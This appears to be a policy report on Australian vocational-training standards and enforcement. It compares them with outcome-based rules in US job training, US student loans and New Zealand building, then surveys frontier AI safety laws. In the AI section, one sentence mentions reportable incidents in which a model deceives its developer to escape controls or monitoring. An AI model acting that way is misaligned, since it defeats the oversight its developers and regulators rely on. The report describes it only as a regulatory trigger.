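| Workforce | 3 | Staff numbers, teaching credentials, current industry skills |
| Governance | 4 | Integrity, clear responsibilities, risk management, self-monitoring |

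Each standard states an outcome in one sentence, then lists performance indicators that the provider "demonstrates". The outcome of Standard 2.2, for example, is that people receive advice before enrolling about whether a course suits them. The provider must show that it has procedures for reviewing their skills, including reading, numeracy and digital literacy, and that it advises them based on the review. A college that signed up people who could not read the loan form would have breached this standard, unless it had warned them that the course was unsuitable.

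The Australian Government's separate *Compliance Standards for NVR Registered Training Organisations* (2025) set requirements that an auditor can usually check with a yes or no. Advertisements must be accurate and identify any outside firm that recruits students. Providers may not guarantee that a student will pass, or promise a job outcome they do not control. They must keep students' completed assessments for two years after the course and records of certificates for 30 years. They must also declare their compliance every year. A third document, the Credential Policy, lists the qualifications that trainers and assessors need.

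Officials separated the documents because they thought the old mixture of requirements had distracted providers. DEWR, the federal department now responsible for training policy, explains in *Revised Standards for RTOs* that the 2015 Standards combined large and small requirements that "did not clearly link to quality VET". In *Revised standards support high-quality training for VET students*, Andrew Giles, the minister who signed the new instruments, counted more than 59 clauses and 140 subclauses in the old rules and argued that this led to a focus on administration. The Australian Government also wanted providers to do more than meet "tick and flick" obligations, and deliberately used words such as "effectively" so that judgements would be less binary.

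The change took about four years of consultation. Officials consulted the public on a draft from November 2022 to January 2023. Regulators helped to pilot the draft in late 2023, partly to test whether they could measure providers' performance against it. Ministers endorsed the policy in May 2024. The government did not have to prepare an impact analysis, so it introduced the standards without the formal comparison of options that had preceded the 2015 rules.

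### The same requirements in 2015 and 2025

The requirements on training time and validation show how much the wording changed. The time students spend in training had been a weak point in the loan years. Validation is the provider's review of its own assessments.

| Requirement | 2015 Standards | 2025 Outcome Standards |
|---|---|---|
| Time for training | The "amount of training" must fit the training package and enable each learner to meet each unit. The provider sets the amount, considering the learner's existing skills, how it teaches, and how many units it is delivering | Training must enable students to attain the skills. The provider shows that it is paced to give "sufficient time for instruction, practice, feedback and assessment" |
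| Review of assessments | Every course at least once in five years, and half of them in the first three. The review must include a random sample big enough to represent all the assessments | Every course at least once in five years, and sooner if risks, changes or feedback call for it. The provider decides the sample size according to risk |

Neither version sets a minimum number of hours. The hypothetical diploma described earlier had 240 hours of classes, and its college claimed another 960 hours of private study. Under the 2015 wording, an auditor had to argue that this amount was wrong for those particular learners. Under the 2025 wording, an auditor can also ask the college and its students when the students practised and who gave them feedback. This is an improvement, because reading alone at home may count as instruction but includes no feedback from a teacher.

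The college can still argue that online quizzes provide practice and feedback. The Australian Government says a provider deciding what counts as "sufficient time" should consider its students, its way of teaching, industry expectations, and the difficulty of the skills. So the provider still decides, and ASQA reviews its reasons. The 2025 instrument also lacks the common definition of "amount of training" that ASQA recommended in 2017.

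The 2025 rules on validation are further from measuring results than the old ones. Suppose a college made 1,000 assessment decisions and reviewed a random sample of 50. If ten were wrong, it could estimate that about 200 of the 1,000 were wrong, with a margin of error. If it picked the 50 because they looked risky, it might find more mistakes, but it could not estimate how common mistakes were overall. The government reasonably wanted to let providers concentrate on likely problems, but it could have kept a small random sample as well.

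The 2015 samples did not measure graduates' skills either. Under both sets of rules, reviewers mostly judge recorded evidence, and people who taught the course may take part in the review as long as they do not decide the result alone. But for courses that train assessors, someone with no other involvement with the provider must do the review after the first group of students finishes.

### Whether the Outcome Standards measure outcomes

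In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, a training provider's output is people who can do a job. Of the 23 standards, only Standard 1.1 is directly about the skills students gain, and it requires training that "enables" students to attain them. No standard sets a figure for completions, employment or results in a test run by someone outside the provider, and none sets up such a test.

The performance indicators are mostly about what providers do. The Australian Government says they "specify the actions" a provider must demonstrate to meet each standard. A count of the legal text gives 79 main indicators. Ten require a provider to show how it does something, such as deciding how many trainers it needs. Another ten require it to have a system, procedures or something similar. Most of the rest describe services or good practice, such as answering students' queries promptly.

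The Outcome Standards are therefore mainly management-based rules. A provider decides how to teach, assess and manage its risks, and shows ASQA that its arrangements work. The Compliance Standards and the Credential Policy consist mostly of process standards. An outcome standard in the stricter sense might require nine in ten of a random sample of graduates to pass a practical test set by outside examiners. Providers could respond by coaching students for the test or turning weaker applicants away, so such a rule would not necessarily be better.

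The government's label still has some basis, because the outcome sentences are part of the law and ASQA considers compliance with each standard. On a plain reading, a college with excellent plans whose students learned nothing would breach Standard 1.1. ASQA could try to prove this with evidence from employers, or by having an expert question graduates. But the indicators set out what a provider must show to meet the standard, and a provider that has shown all of them has a strong argument that it complies. As under the 2015 rules, how far the Outcome Standards are about results therefore depends on what evidence ASQA collects.

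Management-based rules may suit a sector as varied as vocational training, because a single rule for a university, a secondary school and a firm that teaches only first aid would either be very general or fit some of them badly.

### Objections to looser rules

Providers have complained about both detailed rules and inconsistent auditors, and looser wording may make the inconsistency worse. Two auditors are more likely to disagree about whether training is "engaging" or facilities are "fit-for-purpose" than about whether a provider reviewed half of its courses within three years. ASQA had asked the council's 2012 review for standards that people could interpret consistently. Vague terms could also make a decision harder to defend on appeal, because a college can bring its own expert to say that it allowed sufficient time.

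Standard 2.5 requires a learning environment that supports diversity. Freedom for Faith, a religious advocacy group, objected to the accompanying guidance, worried that it would harm faith-based providers. Giles (2025) replied that the standards did not override existing laws and that the explanatory statement would make this clear. The final statement says that this part of the standards does not affect two sections of the Sex Discrimination Act.

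Toner points out that nobody can specify in a contract exactly what good training is. The same is true of standards. If a standard lists the components of good training, a provider can supply each one cheaply. If it requires only that training be good, the auditor has to decide what counts, and providers have reason to ask in advance what the auditor will accept. This is one way that supporting documents build up around general rules, as they had by 2014.

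The federal department has published a policy guide to the 2025 rules, and ASQA has written practice guides that describe good practice and known risks, according to ASQA's *2025 Standards for RTOs*. Providers need this help, especially small ones that cannot afford consultants. But anxious providers and auditors short of time may treat every suggestion in a guide as compulsory.

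## What has been found since 2024

ASQA has had little time to apply the 2025 rules, and most of the misconduct it has uncovered since late 2024 took place under the older ones. By 31 March 2026 it had cancelled more than 43,000 qualifications and statements of attainment (certificates for individual units), according to an ASQA release reprinted in South Asia Times as *Tribunal affirms cancellation of Gills College registration*. ASQA said it had deregistered 15 providers in this campaign.

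### Certificates issued without training

One of the first cases was Luvium, which traded as Australia Education & Career College. ASQA found that between January 2023 and October 2024 the company had issued qualifications without proper training or assessment, according to Aussie Childcare Network's *Australian Skills Quality Authority cancels qualifications of more than 6400 former students*. ASQA wrote to 7,360 former students, and more than 6,400 did not reply. ASQA cancelled their certificates in November 2024.

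ASQA's *Regulation Report* (2025) for the year to June 2025 names Luvium and six other providers, whose former students lost more than 25,500 certificates. ASQA cancelled more than 17,800 other certificates from July 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Regulation Report* (2026). Together, these figures come to about 43,300, which matches the published total. The match is reassuring because ASQA had to correct the cancellation data in one of its quarterly reports, according to its *Regulation reporting* page.

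The Australian Government lists early childhood education, aged care, disability support, construction and the automotive trades among the industries affected. Small children and people with dementia would struggle to report an untrained carer. In June 2026, ASQA told providers that some of the cancelled certificates were trainers' own teaching qualifications. A provider that employed such a trainer must check whether the trainer's past marking is reliable and reassess students if necessary. ASQA had warned of this danger in its 2017 review of short courses.

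ASQA opened a confidential tip-off line in October 2023 for students, staff and others. It received 3,127 tip-offs in 2024–25 and 3,708 in the following nine months, a rise it attributed partly to publicity about the cancellations. In its reports, ASQA credits the cancellations to "extensive compliance investigations" but does not state how many of these began with a tip-off. At the end of March 2026 it was handling more than 232 serious matters involving 159 providers. All concerned alleged fraud, such as selling qualifications or inventing assessment records, and involved other bodies, such as the immigration department or licensing authorities.

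It makes sense that outsiders and insiders would expose this kind of fraud more often than routine audits, because a college that invents assessments can produce a complete file for an auditor but cannot easily control what a former employee tells ASQA. The reports do not give the audit histories of the deregistered providers, so it is unclear how many had recently passed an audit, though each had persuaded a regulator to register it.

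Aussie Childcare Network's *Qualification integrity crisis* reports that Southern Academy's cancelled certificates run from January 2022 to 1 July 2025. The Australia Today's *Hundreds of students set to lose qualifications* reports that ASQA proposed to cancel certificates issued by a Melbourne training centre between May 2023 and 23 July 2025. The Outcome Standards took effect only three weeks before the end of that second period, so these cases are mostly evidence about the 2015 Standards and the student-centred audits that ASQA adopted in 2016, which did not stop some colleges from issuing worthless certificates for two years or more.

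The recent cases also help in judging the rival explanations of the loan scandal. VET FEE-HELP had stopped taking new students years earlier, so loan payments cannot explain these cases. ASQA described other motives in its risk priorities for 2025–26, including student visas, migration, and government-funded jobs that require a particular qualification. Buyers who want only the certificate are unlikely to complain, as New South Wales's anti-corruption commission found with trade licences. But the loans probably explain the scale of the earlier abuse. More than 185,000 students had VET FEE-HELP debts cancelled, while the recent cases had affected perhaps 40,000 people by March 2026.

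### The 2024 audit of ASQA's fraud controls

In October 2024, shortly before Luvium's former students lost their certificates, ANAO reported that ASQA's own arrangements for controlling fraud were "partly effective". ASQA's plan for 2022 to 2024, based on a policy written in 2013, listed seven internal fraud risks and only one external risk, which concerned false or misleading information. The plan did not cover ASQA's work as a regulator, so it included little about fraud by colleges.

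The auditors thought the tip-off line and information sharing with other agencies were appropriate ways to detect fraud, but ASQA had never checked how well they worked. Its investigators had no consistent written procedures. The auditors also found that the evidence did not support the chief executive's certification, in ASQA's 2022–23 annual report, that the agency had suitable processes for preventing, detecting and investigating fraud.

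ANAO made three recommendations. ASQA accepted two, to clarify staff roles and to document how it evaluates its controls. It only partly accepted the third, to extend its fraud plan to its regulatory work. It argued that the federal fraud rules exist to protect public resources, whereas fraud by colleges may harm students and employers without costing the government anything. This is a fair reading of the rules, but it doesn't explain why a regulator whose main problem is fraudulent colleges should leave them out of its fraud plan.

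ASQA promised to finish a new fraud control plan for 2024 to 2026, but the draft that the auditors saw in July 2024 still left out regulatory fraud. In its annual report for 2024–25, ASQA (2025) certified that it had prepared fraud risk assessments and control plans, but the auditors had found a similar certificate unsupported two years before.

Changes in enforcement are easier to see. ASQA's Integrity Unit made 88 unannounced visits in 2024–25 to colleges that teach overseas students. The government gave ASQA an extra $4.7 million for enforcement in 2025–26 and another $4.8 million for 2026–27, of which it expects to recover about $3.3 million through charges.

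ANAO mostly examined plans, roles and records, much as ASQA's auditors did at colleges in the loan years. It did not estimate how much fraud ASQA was missing. ASQA cancelled thousands of certificates within weeks of the report, so it had caught some large frauds despite its poor paperwork.

### Early results under the 2025 Standards

ASQA now calls its audits "performance assessments" and chooses which providers to assess based on signs of risk. The table shows the results it has published for the last year of the old standards and the first nine months of the new ones.

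| Period | Assessments | Non-compliant | Back in compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to June 2025 | 284 | 221 (78%) | 102 (46% of those that failed) |
| July to September 2025 | 81 | 59 (73%) | 12 (20% of those that failed) |
| July to December 2025 | 82 | 30 (37%) | Not published |
| July 2025 to March 2026 | 116 | 45 (39%) | Not published |

The apparent improvement under the new standards is probably due to a change in how ASQA counts. ASQA's *Regulation Report* (2025) lists 59 non-compliant providers for the September quarter, but its *Regulation Report* (2026) lists only 30 for the half-year that includes that quarter. ASQA said that it had "realigned" its categories of activity during the year and that it keeps refining its calculations. It also does not separate findings under the new standards from findings under the old ones. Nobody outside ASQA can tell from these figures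 whether providers are now doing better or worse.

In a rough comparison, the share of providers that failed at first in 2024–25 was close to the 74 per cent that ASQA reported for 2011 to 2014. But fewer than half of the providers that failed in 2024–25 were later found compliant, compared with almost four in five in the earlier period. As a result, 42 per cent of the providers assessed in 2024–25 had not returned to compliance, against 16 per cent in 2011 to 2014.

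Some of this difference must come from ASQA choosing riskier providers, and some providers may still have been fixing faults when the year ended. ASQA also seems less willing to let failing providers return to compliance through negotiation. It can offer an "agreement to rectify", with set actions and deadlines, to a provider that shows it is willing and able to improve. It made 26 such agreements in 2024–25 and none in the next nine months. Most of the 102 providers that returned to compliance did so without one.

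Full assessments have become rare. ASQA completed 1,515 audits in 2013–14, when it regulated about as many providers as it does now. At its pace in the nine months to March 2026, it would assess about 155 providers a year, or 4 per cent. It now relies more on narrower checks, including 355 "evidence reviews" in those nine months, compared with 58 in all of 2024–25. The change may be a sensible use of staff, since routine audits seldom found the worst colleges. But a college that attracts no tip-offs and shows no other sign of risk may have little reason to expect a thorough inspection.

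ASQA closes more colleges than it did in the loan years. In the nine months to March 2026 it made 80 decisions to cancel or refuse to renew a registration, involving 43 providers, up from 47 decisions in the same months of 2023–24. Providers can appeal to a tribunal, where five cases reached a contested hearing and ASQA won four. *Tribunal Backs ASQA Decision to Deregister Non-Compliant Training Provider* (Mulder 2025) reports that the tribunal upheld ASQA's decision against DSA Ventures, whose qualifications ASQA had found to be fraudulent. ASQA's internal reviewers overturned decisions more often, in 19 of 48 cases, though a provider may have fixed its faults before the review.

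In its corporate plan, ASQA (2026) called the move to the new standards a "multi-year endeavour". Its current risk priorities suggest that it sees dishonest operators as a main threat to the system. The ASQA's *Regulatory action* page names four:

- provider governance, market conduct and non-genuine operations
- the quality, sufficiency and suitability of training
- the integrity of qualifications and of students' skills
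- transparency and accountability in complex and international training arrangements

Under the first of these, ASQA lists colleges that deliberately teach nothing, owners who hide behind other people, and operators who reopen under a new name after losing their registration. The previous year's list included several concerns that had also arisen in the loan years, such as courses far below the recommended length making it hard for careful providers to compete, and unregulated brokers selling qualifications. The brokers now sell "recognition of prior learning", which lets experienced workers gain a qualification without taking the course. ASQA thinks providers are "almost certainly" under-reporting how often they grant it.

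### Students who acted in good faith

ASQA has told providers that a cancelled qualification "does not, in itself, indicate individual misconduct", but the consequences are the same whether or not the student did anything wrong. Former students must return the certificate and can face civil penalties if they keep using it. Any credit another college gave them for it is void. They must retrain or have a provider formally recognise their existing skills before they can work again in a job that requires the qualification.

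Saxon Rice, ASQA's chief executive, defended the Luvium cancellations on grounds of public safety. ASQA also says it has not cancelled certificates over minor breaches. If a college assessed nobody properly, its certificates are not evidence of skill, even for students who are good at the job.

Students can find it hard to prove that they were trained. ASQA notifies people and invites them to send evidence that they received the training and assessment. By the second half of 2025 about a fifth of those notified had replied, and none had sent adequate evidence, according to The Australia Today's *From engineering to childcare*. Almost nobody may have been trained, but one would expect the same result if honest students had kept little paperwork and the college that held their assessments had closed. The lack of replies from the rest is also hard to interpret, because some people will have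 moved, left Australia or mistaken the letter for a scam.

A practical test by someone outside the college would show whether the person can do the job, which the documents cannot. In 2018 Braithwaite proposed Master Assessors, who could have run such tests, but the 2025 rules do not include them.

Suppose ASQA found that a college with 7,000 graduates had falsified its records, and Master Assessors tested 100 of them at random. If five passed, ASQA could easily defend cancelling all the certificates, provided that any graduate could keep theirs by passing the test. If 60 passed, cancelling them all would take certificates from about 4,200 competent people (give or take 700), and ASQA would do better to test everyone. If each test cost $500 (an invented figure), the sample would cost $50,000 and testing all 7,000 would cost $3.5 million, or about three-quarters of the extra enforcement money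 for 2025–26.

The pass rate in such a scheme would look too high, because many graduates would not turn up and those who did would probably be the more capable ones. Some graduates would have learned the work on the job after a college taught them nothing, which matters little to an employer but would make the college look better than it was. A half-day test also cannot show how someone treats a frightened child over months.

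A person whose certificate was cancelled can go to another provider, which will assess their skills itself and issue a new one. This remedy relies on the same kind of assessment that failed the first time. If the new provider is also careless, the person will have paid twice and their next employer still won't know whether they have the skills.

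## What happened where rules measured results

No version of Australia's rules made a provider's registration depend on how its graduates did in an independent test. Governments elsewhere have tied money or permission to results in job training, student lending and house building. Those rules also failed, but in different ways from the Australian audits.

### Counting jobs on the right day

The US Congress passed the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) in 1982 to help poor Americans gain skills and find work. More than 620 local centres ran the programme and chose whom to admit and how to train them. The federal government judged the centres mainly on their trainees' employment and wages. A statistical model adjusted each centre's targets for the local economy and the kinds of people it served. A centre that did well could add as much as 20 to 30 per cent to its regular budget, according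 to *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002). The centre could not pay this money to staff as bonuses, but could spend it more freely than its regular funds.

At first, centres were judged on whether trainees had a job on the day the centre closed their case. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe how centres used their control over that date. Under an earlier programme, some centres had kept cases open for two or three years after last seeing the trainee, so JTPA required them to close a case within 90 days of the last training service. Centres typically closed the cases of employed trainees on the last day of training, closed others as soon as the person found work, and held the rest until the ninetieth day. If they had closed every case on the last day of training, their employment rate would have been about 20 per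 cent lower.

This pattern could be innocent, since a centre might spend the 90 days helping people find work. The timing of closures at the end of the year is harder to excuse. Suppose a centre must place 64 per cent of its trainees and has closed 200 cases, 132 of them (66 per cent) with a job. It also has ten unemployed trainees whose 90 days have not run out. Closing their cases now would cut its rate to 63 per cent and lose it the reward, so it waits for the new year. A centre at 75 per cent would meet the target even if it closed all ten, and one at 50 per cent would miss it either way, so neither has this reason to wait. These figures are invented, but Courty and Marschke found that centres far above or far below their target did close unemployed trainees' cases sooner.

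The centres that managed their figures most also produced the smallest earnings gains per trainee. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke conclude that the practice took staff time away from training. Badly run centres may also have been more inclined to manage their figures.

In 1990 the government began replacing these measures with ones that followed trainees for three months after their case closed. Courty and Marschke then surveyed managers at centres around the country. Nine of the 11 who answered this part of the survey said staff had begun monitoring trainees for the full three months. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothes during that time, and staff pressed employers to keep trainees on until the third month. All the managers said their centre stopped contacting trainees after that.

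A randomised experiment at 16 centres made it possible to check whether the official measures identified useful training. Researchers assigned accepted applicants by lot to the programme or to a control group that could not join for 18 months. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, sorted the adults into 43 overlapping groups by traits such as age, schooling and training centre. They estimated how much the programme had raised each group's earnings and employment after 18 and 30 months, then checked whether the groups that scored well on the official measures had gained the most.

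The measures mostly did not identify the groups that gained most. None explained more than about 12 per cent of the variation in gains between groups. The one that reached 12 per cent was women's wages on leaving, and groups with higher wages had smaller gains in employment. Estimates for small groups are noisy, which would keep these percentages low even for a good measure. But higher scores on the measures of women's employment also went with smaller gains in seven of eight comparisons. The measures of men's employment did better, with a positive link that was significant at the 10 per cent level in three of eight comparisons. Counting jobs 13 weeks later usually weakened the link.

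One reason is that the measures recorded whether trainees had jobs, not whether the training had got them those jobs. A trainee who would have earned $15,000 without the programme and earned $15,200 after it would make a centre look better than one who went from $4,000 to $7,000, even though the second gained 15 times as much. Good training can also lead people to study further, which lowers their earnings at first.

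The measures therefore gave centres a reason to choose applicants who would do well anyway, a practice researchers call "cream skimming". The evidence that they did so is mixed. One study of Tennessee, which Heckman and colleagues review, estimated that the share of trainees placed in jobs would have been 61.6 per cent instead of 70.7 if eligible people had taken part at random. Some of that gap reflects who chose to apply, rather than whom the centres selected. In Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers favoured the applicants with the worst prospects, against their centre's financial interest.

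Choosing the easiest trainees, known as cream skimming, may also have done little to reduce the programme's total gains. The estimated gain for women was roughly $800 over 18 months across most of the range of earnings, and zero for the bottom fifth, assuming that training did not change how people ranked against one another. If that estimate is right, the main objection to cream skimming is unfairness. Adjusting rewards can reduce cream skimming, but only partly. Courty, Kim and Marschke found in *Curbing Creamskimming* that staff enrolled more people from a group when the rules made serving that group more rewarding, but could still choose among its members.

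This evidence does not show that the centres would have done better without targets. The experiment could not show whether the rewards made staff work harder, and many analysts considered the system a success. In *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, Barnow and Smith (2004) reviewed the wider research and found more evidence of strategic behaviour than of greater benefit to trainees.

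### Defaults after the third year

Under VET FEE-HELP, a college kept its fees even if its students never earned enough to repay their loans. American colleges generally lose access to federal loans if the default rate among their former students is above 40 per cent in one year, or at least 30 per cent for three years running.

According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Official Cohort Default Rates for Schools*, a college's cohort default rate is the share of its borrowers starting repayment in a given fiscal year who default before the end of the second following fiscal year. A default therefore counts against the college only if it happens within two to three years of the start of repayment, depending on when repayment began. A loan is in default for this purpose only after 360 days without payment. Borrowers in difficulty can also ask for "forbearance", which suspends payments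 while interest keeps growing. The formula counts borrowers in forbearance as repaying.

A college can take advantage of this. If a borrower is tracked for three years and spends 25 months of that time in forbearance, the loan cannot become 360 days overdue before tracking ends. For a borrower tracked for only two years, 13 months is enough.

*Federal Student Loans* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined nine consultants that colleges had hired to keep their default rates down. Five of them, serving about 800 colleges, encouraged forbearance over options that might have suited the borrower better, such as payments tied to income. Four sent borrowers unrequested forbearance forms. One wrongly told borrowers that default could cost them their food benefits, and another offered gift cards. Eight of the nine had no client that paid them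 to contact struggling borrowers after the counting period. The nine were not a representative sample, so the findings don't show how common such tactics were.

National data suggest that many defaults were delayed rather than prevented. Among borrowers who began repaying in 2013 and spent at least 18 months in forbearance, 1.7 per cent defaulted during the counting period and 9.4 per cent in the following year. The share of all borrowers who spent that long in forbearance had doubled in four years, from 10 to 20 per cent. Officials attributed part of the general growth in forbearance to the recession. But at the 364 colleges whose default rates fell most, the share of former students paying down their loans fell by half. A typical borrower with $30,000 in loans would pay an extra $6,742 in interest after three years in forbearance.

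When GAO recalculated the default rates without borrowers in long-term forbearance who had not defaulted, the number of colleges at or above 30 per cent rose from 35 to 300. This calculation in effect assumes that those borrowers would otherwise have defaulted as often as their classmates, which nobody can check. Still, even a much smaller effect would have mattered to colleges near the threshold.

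The rule had worked better at first. In 1994, 1,028 colleges faced sanctions. The national default rate later fell from 22.4 per cent for borrowers who began repaying in 1990 to 4.5 per cent for those who began in 2003, and officials credit part of the fall to the closure of many high-default colleges. Another part came from Congress lengthening the time a loan could go unpaid before it counted as a default. By 2016 only ten colleges faced sanctions. Eight won appeals, and the two that lost access accounted for 67 of the nearly 590,000 borrowers in default.

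GAO suggested in 1999 that borrowers in forbearance at the end of the period be counted in a later year, but Congress had not made the change by 2018. The 30 and 40 per cent thresholds were still in force in February 2026, when the U.S. Department of Education reported that more than 1,800 institutions had nonpayment rates of 25 per cent or higher.

### Houses that passed and then rotted

On 1 January 1993, New Zealand replaced its detailed building rules, which prescribed methods and materials, with a performance-based code that set out what a building had to achieve. Builders could propose "alternative solutions", which councils or private certifiers could approve by looking at tests, expert advice and comparisons with approved designs. The government wanted more innovation and lower costs.

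Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* how the houses failed. From the mid-1990s a Mediterranean style became popular, with no eaves and a continuous outer skin of plaster or fibre cement over a timber frame. Builders often used untreated timber and left no cavity behind the skin for water to drain through. Wind drove rain into cracks and joints, the water could not get out, and the frames rotted.

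In 2009 the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes had the problem, with a range of 22,000 to 89,000, and that fixing them would cost NZ$11.3 billion. *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* cites estimates of up to NZ$33 billion. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) note in *Weathertight buildings* that many people see the episode as a standard example of how not to carry out performance-based regulation.

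Officials approving a new design had to predict whether it would keep out ten years of rain, much as ASQA had to judge a new college on its plans. The trade magazine Building Today set out the view that the code was sound because no leaky building complied with it. That may be true, but the system still depended on these predictions. Councils also had few ways to learn from one another's mistakes, according to *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation*.

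Layton makes a better objection to blaming the code, which is that the repair bill does not measure the cost of changing the rules. The bill includes some houses that would have leaked under the old rules, and it leaves out the benefits of cheaper or better building elsewhere. Adjusting for price rises alone cuts the bill to NZ$5.6 billion in 1991 money. Layton thought the reform could conceivably have done more good than harm, though only if its benefits were very large.

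By the time owners discovered the rot, many of the builders and developers had closed their companies or disappeared. New Zealand law made each negligent party liable for the shares of those who could not pay, so councils, which can raise local taxes, often paid most of the settlement. The government later offered a scheme in which it and the council would each pay a quarter of approved repair costs. Owners who joined gave up the right to sue either of them, and had to pay the other half themselves or recover it from any remaining liable party.

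### Whether a result can be measured, and in time

These cases suggest that an outcome standard works only if the regulator can measure the result, the result appears soon enough to act on, and someone can still make the firm pay.

Coglianese and Lazer's argument for management-based rules implies that rules about output fit best where results are easy to measure, though a number that is easy to collect may measure the wrong thing. JTPA's purpose was to raise earnings above what trainees would have earned anyway, and nobody can measure that without a comparison group. The experiment at 16 centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost more than $21 million. Australia's 2007 quality indicators had a simpler fault, which was that they relied on opinions and on providers' own marking.

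An outside test of graduates would be cheaper than an experiment and harder for a college to manipulate. In the worked example of two colleges, the minimal college could no longer pass everyone, so it would lose money if it were paid only for students who finished. The thorough college would still make just $100 a student, but it would make $1,300 if it turned away weaker applicants and nine in ten passed. The rule would therefore need some protection for people who are harder to teach.

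Waiting longer to measure results makes the measure more accurate but less useful. A centre that learns in year five that its courses did nothing has already taught them to several more intakes. Counting results sooner gives a quicker answer, but it also gives firms a deadline to work towards. Regulators can reduce this problem by checking a random sample at dates the firm does not know, or by moving unresolved cases into a later count, as GAO proposed. They could have done little of this for the leaky homes, because the damage took years to show and builders put up thousands of similar houses in the meantime.

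Even an accurate and timely measurement can't make a company pay money it doesn't have. PricewaterhouseCoopers' total works out to about NZ$270,000 per home, so a small builder responsible for 20 homes would owe NZ$5.4 million, probably far more than the company was worth. Australian courts had the same problem when they fined colleges already in liquidation. It would arise with any firm that could cause more harm than its assets would cover, including a frontier AI developer.

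A government can hold back part of a firm's payment until the results are known, or require a bond or insurance. It can withhold payment quite easily in job training because it is the customer, but small colleges would struggle to finance their teaching while they waited. Insurance works only if the insurer can price the risk, and New Zealand's insurers failed to identify the main causes of the leaks. Layton adds that when governments rescue people who lose money, firms and buyers have less reason to avoid risks in future.

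In 2003 Peter May, an American political scientist, described New Zealand's leaky buildings as a problem of accountability. Rules that measure results give firms freedom over methods in exchange for responsibility for results, and in New Zealand the responsibility was missing. A government review in 2009 found that many designers thought meeting the building code was the builder's job, while many builders thought it was the council's.

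According to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, the system New Zealand adopted in 2004 was still performance-based but more conservative than the one it replaced. It also required every council that approves buildings to be accredited. To decide whether to accredit a council, assessors examine its skills, resources, procedures, systems and processes.

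## What the law asks frontier AI developers to do

Governments have begun to write laws for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of these laws let each company plan how it will control its own risks. Their main requirement is a safety framework, a document that states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. By December 2026, California required one and the European Union had similar rules in force. New York's law starts on 1 January 2027, and Illinois enacted one in 2026. The United States has no federal law of this kind, though members of Congress have made three substantial proposals.

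### The state laws and the EU rules

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. State bills then moved away from liability and towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and a year after the veto Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws and proposals by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills failed and that the ones that became law were close to what companies already did.

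| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers above the same two thresholds | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Written plan | Published safety framework, reviewed every year | Published safety framework | Framework sent to the regulator, with a public summary where needed |
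| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
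| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |

An operation is one arithmetic step in training, and 10²⁶ is a hundred trillion trillion of them. The number of operations used to train a model is fairly easy to establish but only roughly tracks what the model can do. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls it an imperfect proxy because better methods let developers get the same abilities from less computing. The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk.

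Besides the framework, California's law requires a large developer that releases a new model to publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and the part outsiders played in that assessment. The developer must also regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses only inside the company. The law protects employees who report dangers. CSIS found such protection in most of the rules it compared, but not in the RAISE Act.

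The state laws define a catastrophic risk narrowly. In California it is the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal draft, notes that the harm must come from a "single incident". A model that stole $50 million in each of 30 unrelated thefts would do $1.5 billion of damage without meeting that definition. Developers must also report only a narrow set of incidents, usually ones in which someone has already been hurt. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The EU's rules also cover large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and damage to infrastructure.

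Illinois's law, SB 315, has the same core requirements as California's and New York's but also requires developers to hire an outside auditor. The California and New York bills originally included outside audits, but legislators removed them. Both laws instead require a developer to disclose whether it used outside assessors.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, explains how to do this in its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict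 or withdraw one. Regulators in California and New York have no equivalent power.

### One safety framework, step by step

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. The numbers in this example are invented.

The developer first sets a threshold. California requires the framework to describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds, but the law doesn't specify where they should lie. This developer gives 100 laboratory questions to practising virologists, who answer 60 correctly on average, and decides that any model scoring 60 or more needs extra safeguards. It could instead have required extra safeguards only for models that can guide a beginner through the whole process, which is a much higher bar. Either threshold could satisfy the California law.

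The developer's own staff then run the test. They choose the wording of the questions, which tools the model may use, and how many days to spend trying to improve its answers. The model scores 52, but another team with more time might have got 63 from it.

The developer also decides what the score means. Its framework must explain how it reviews the results and its safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house, but no state official approves the decision. Because the score of 52 is below 60, the developer releases the model with its ordinary safeguards.

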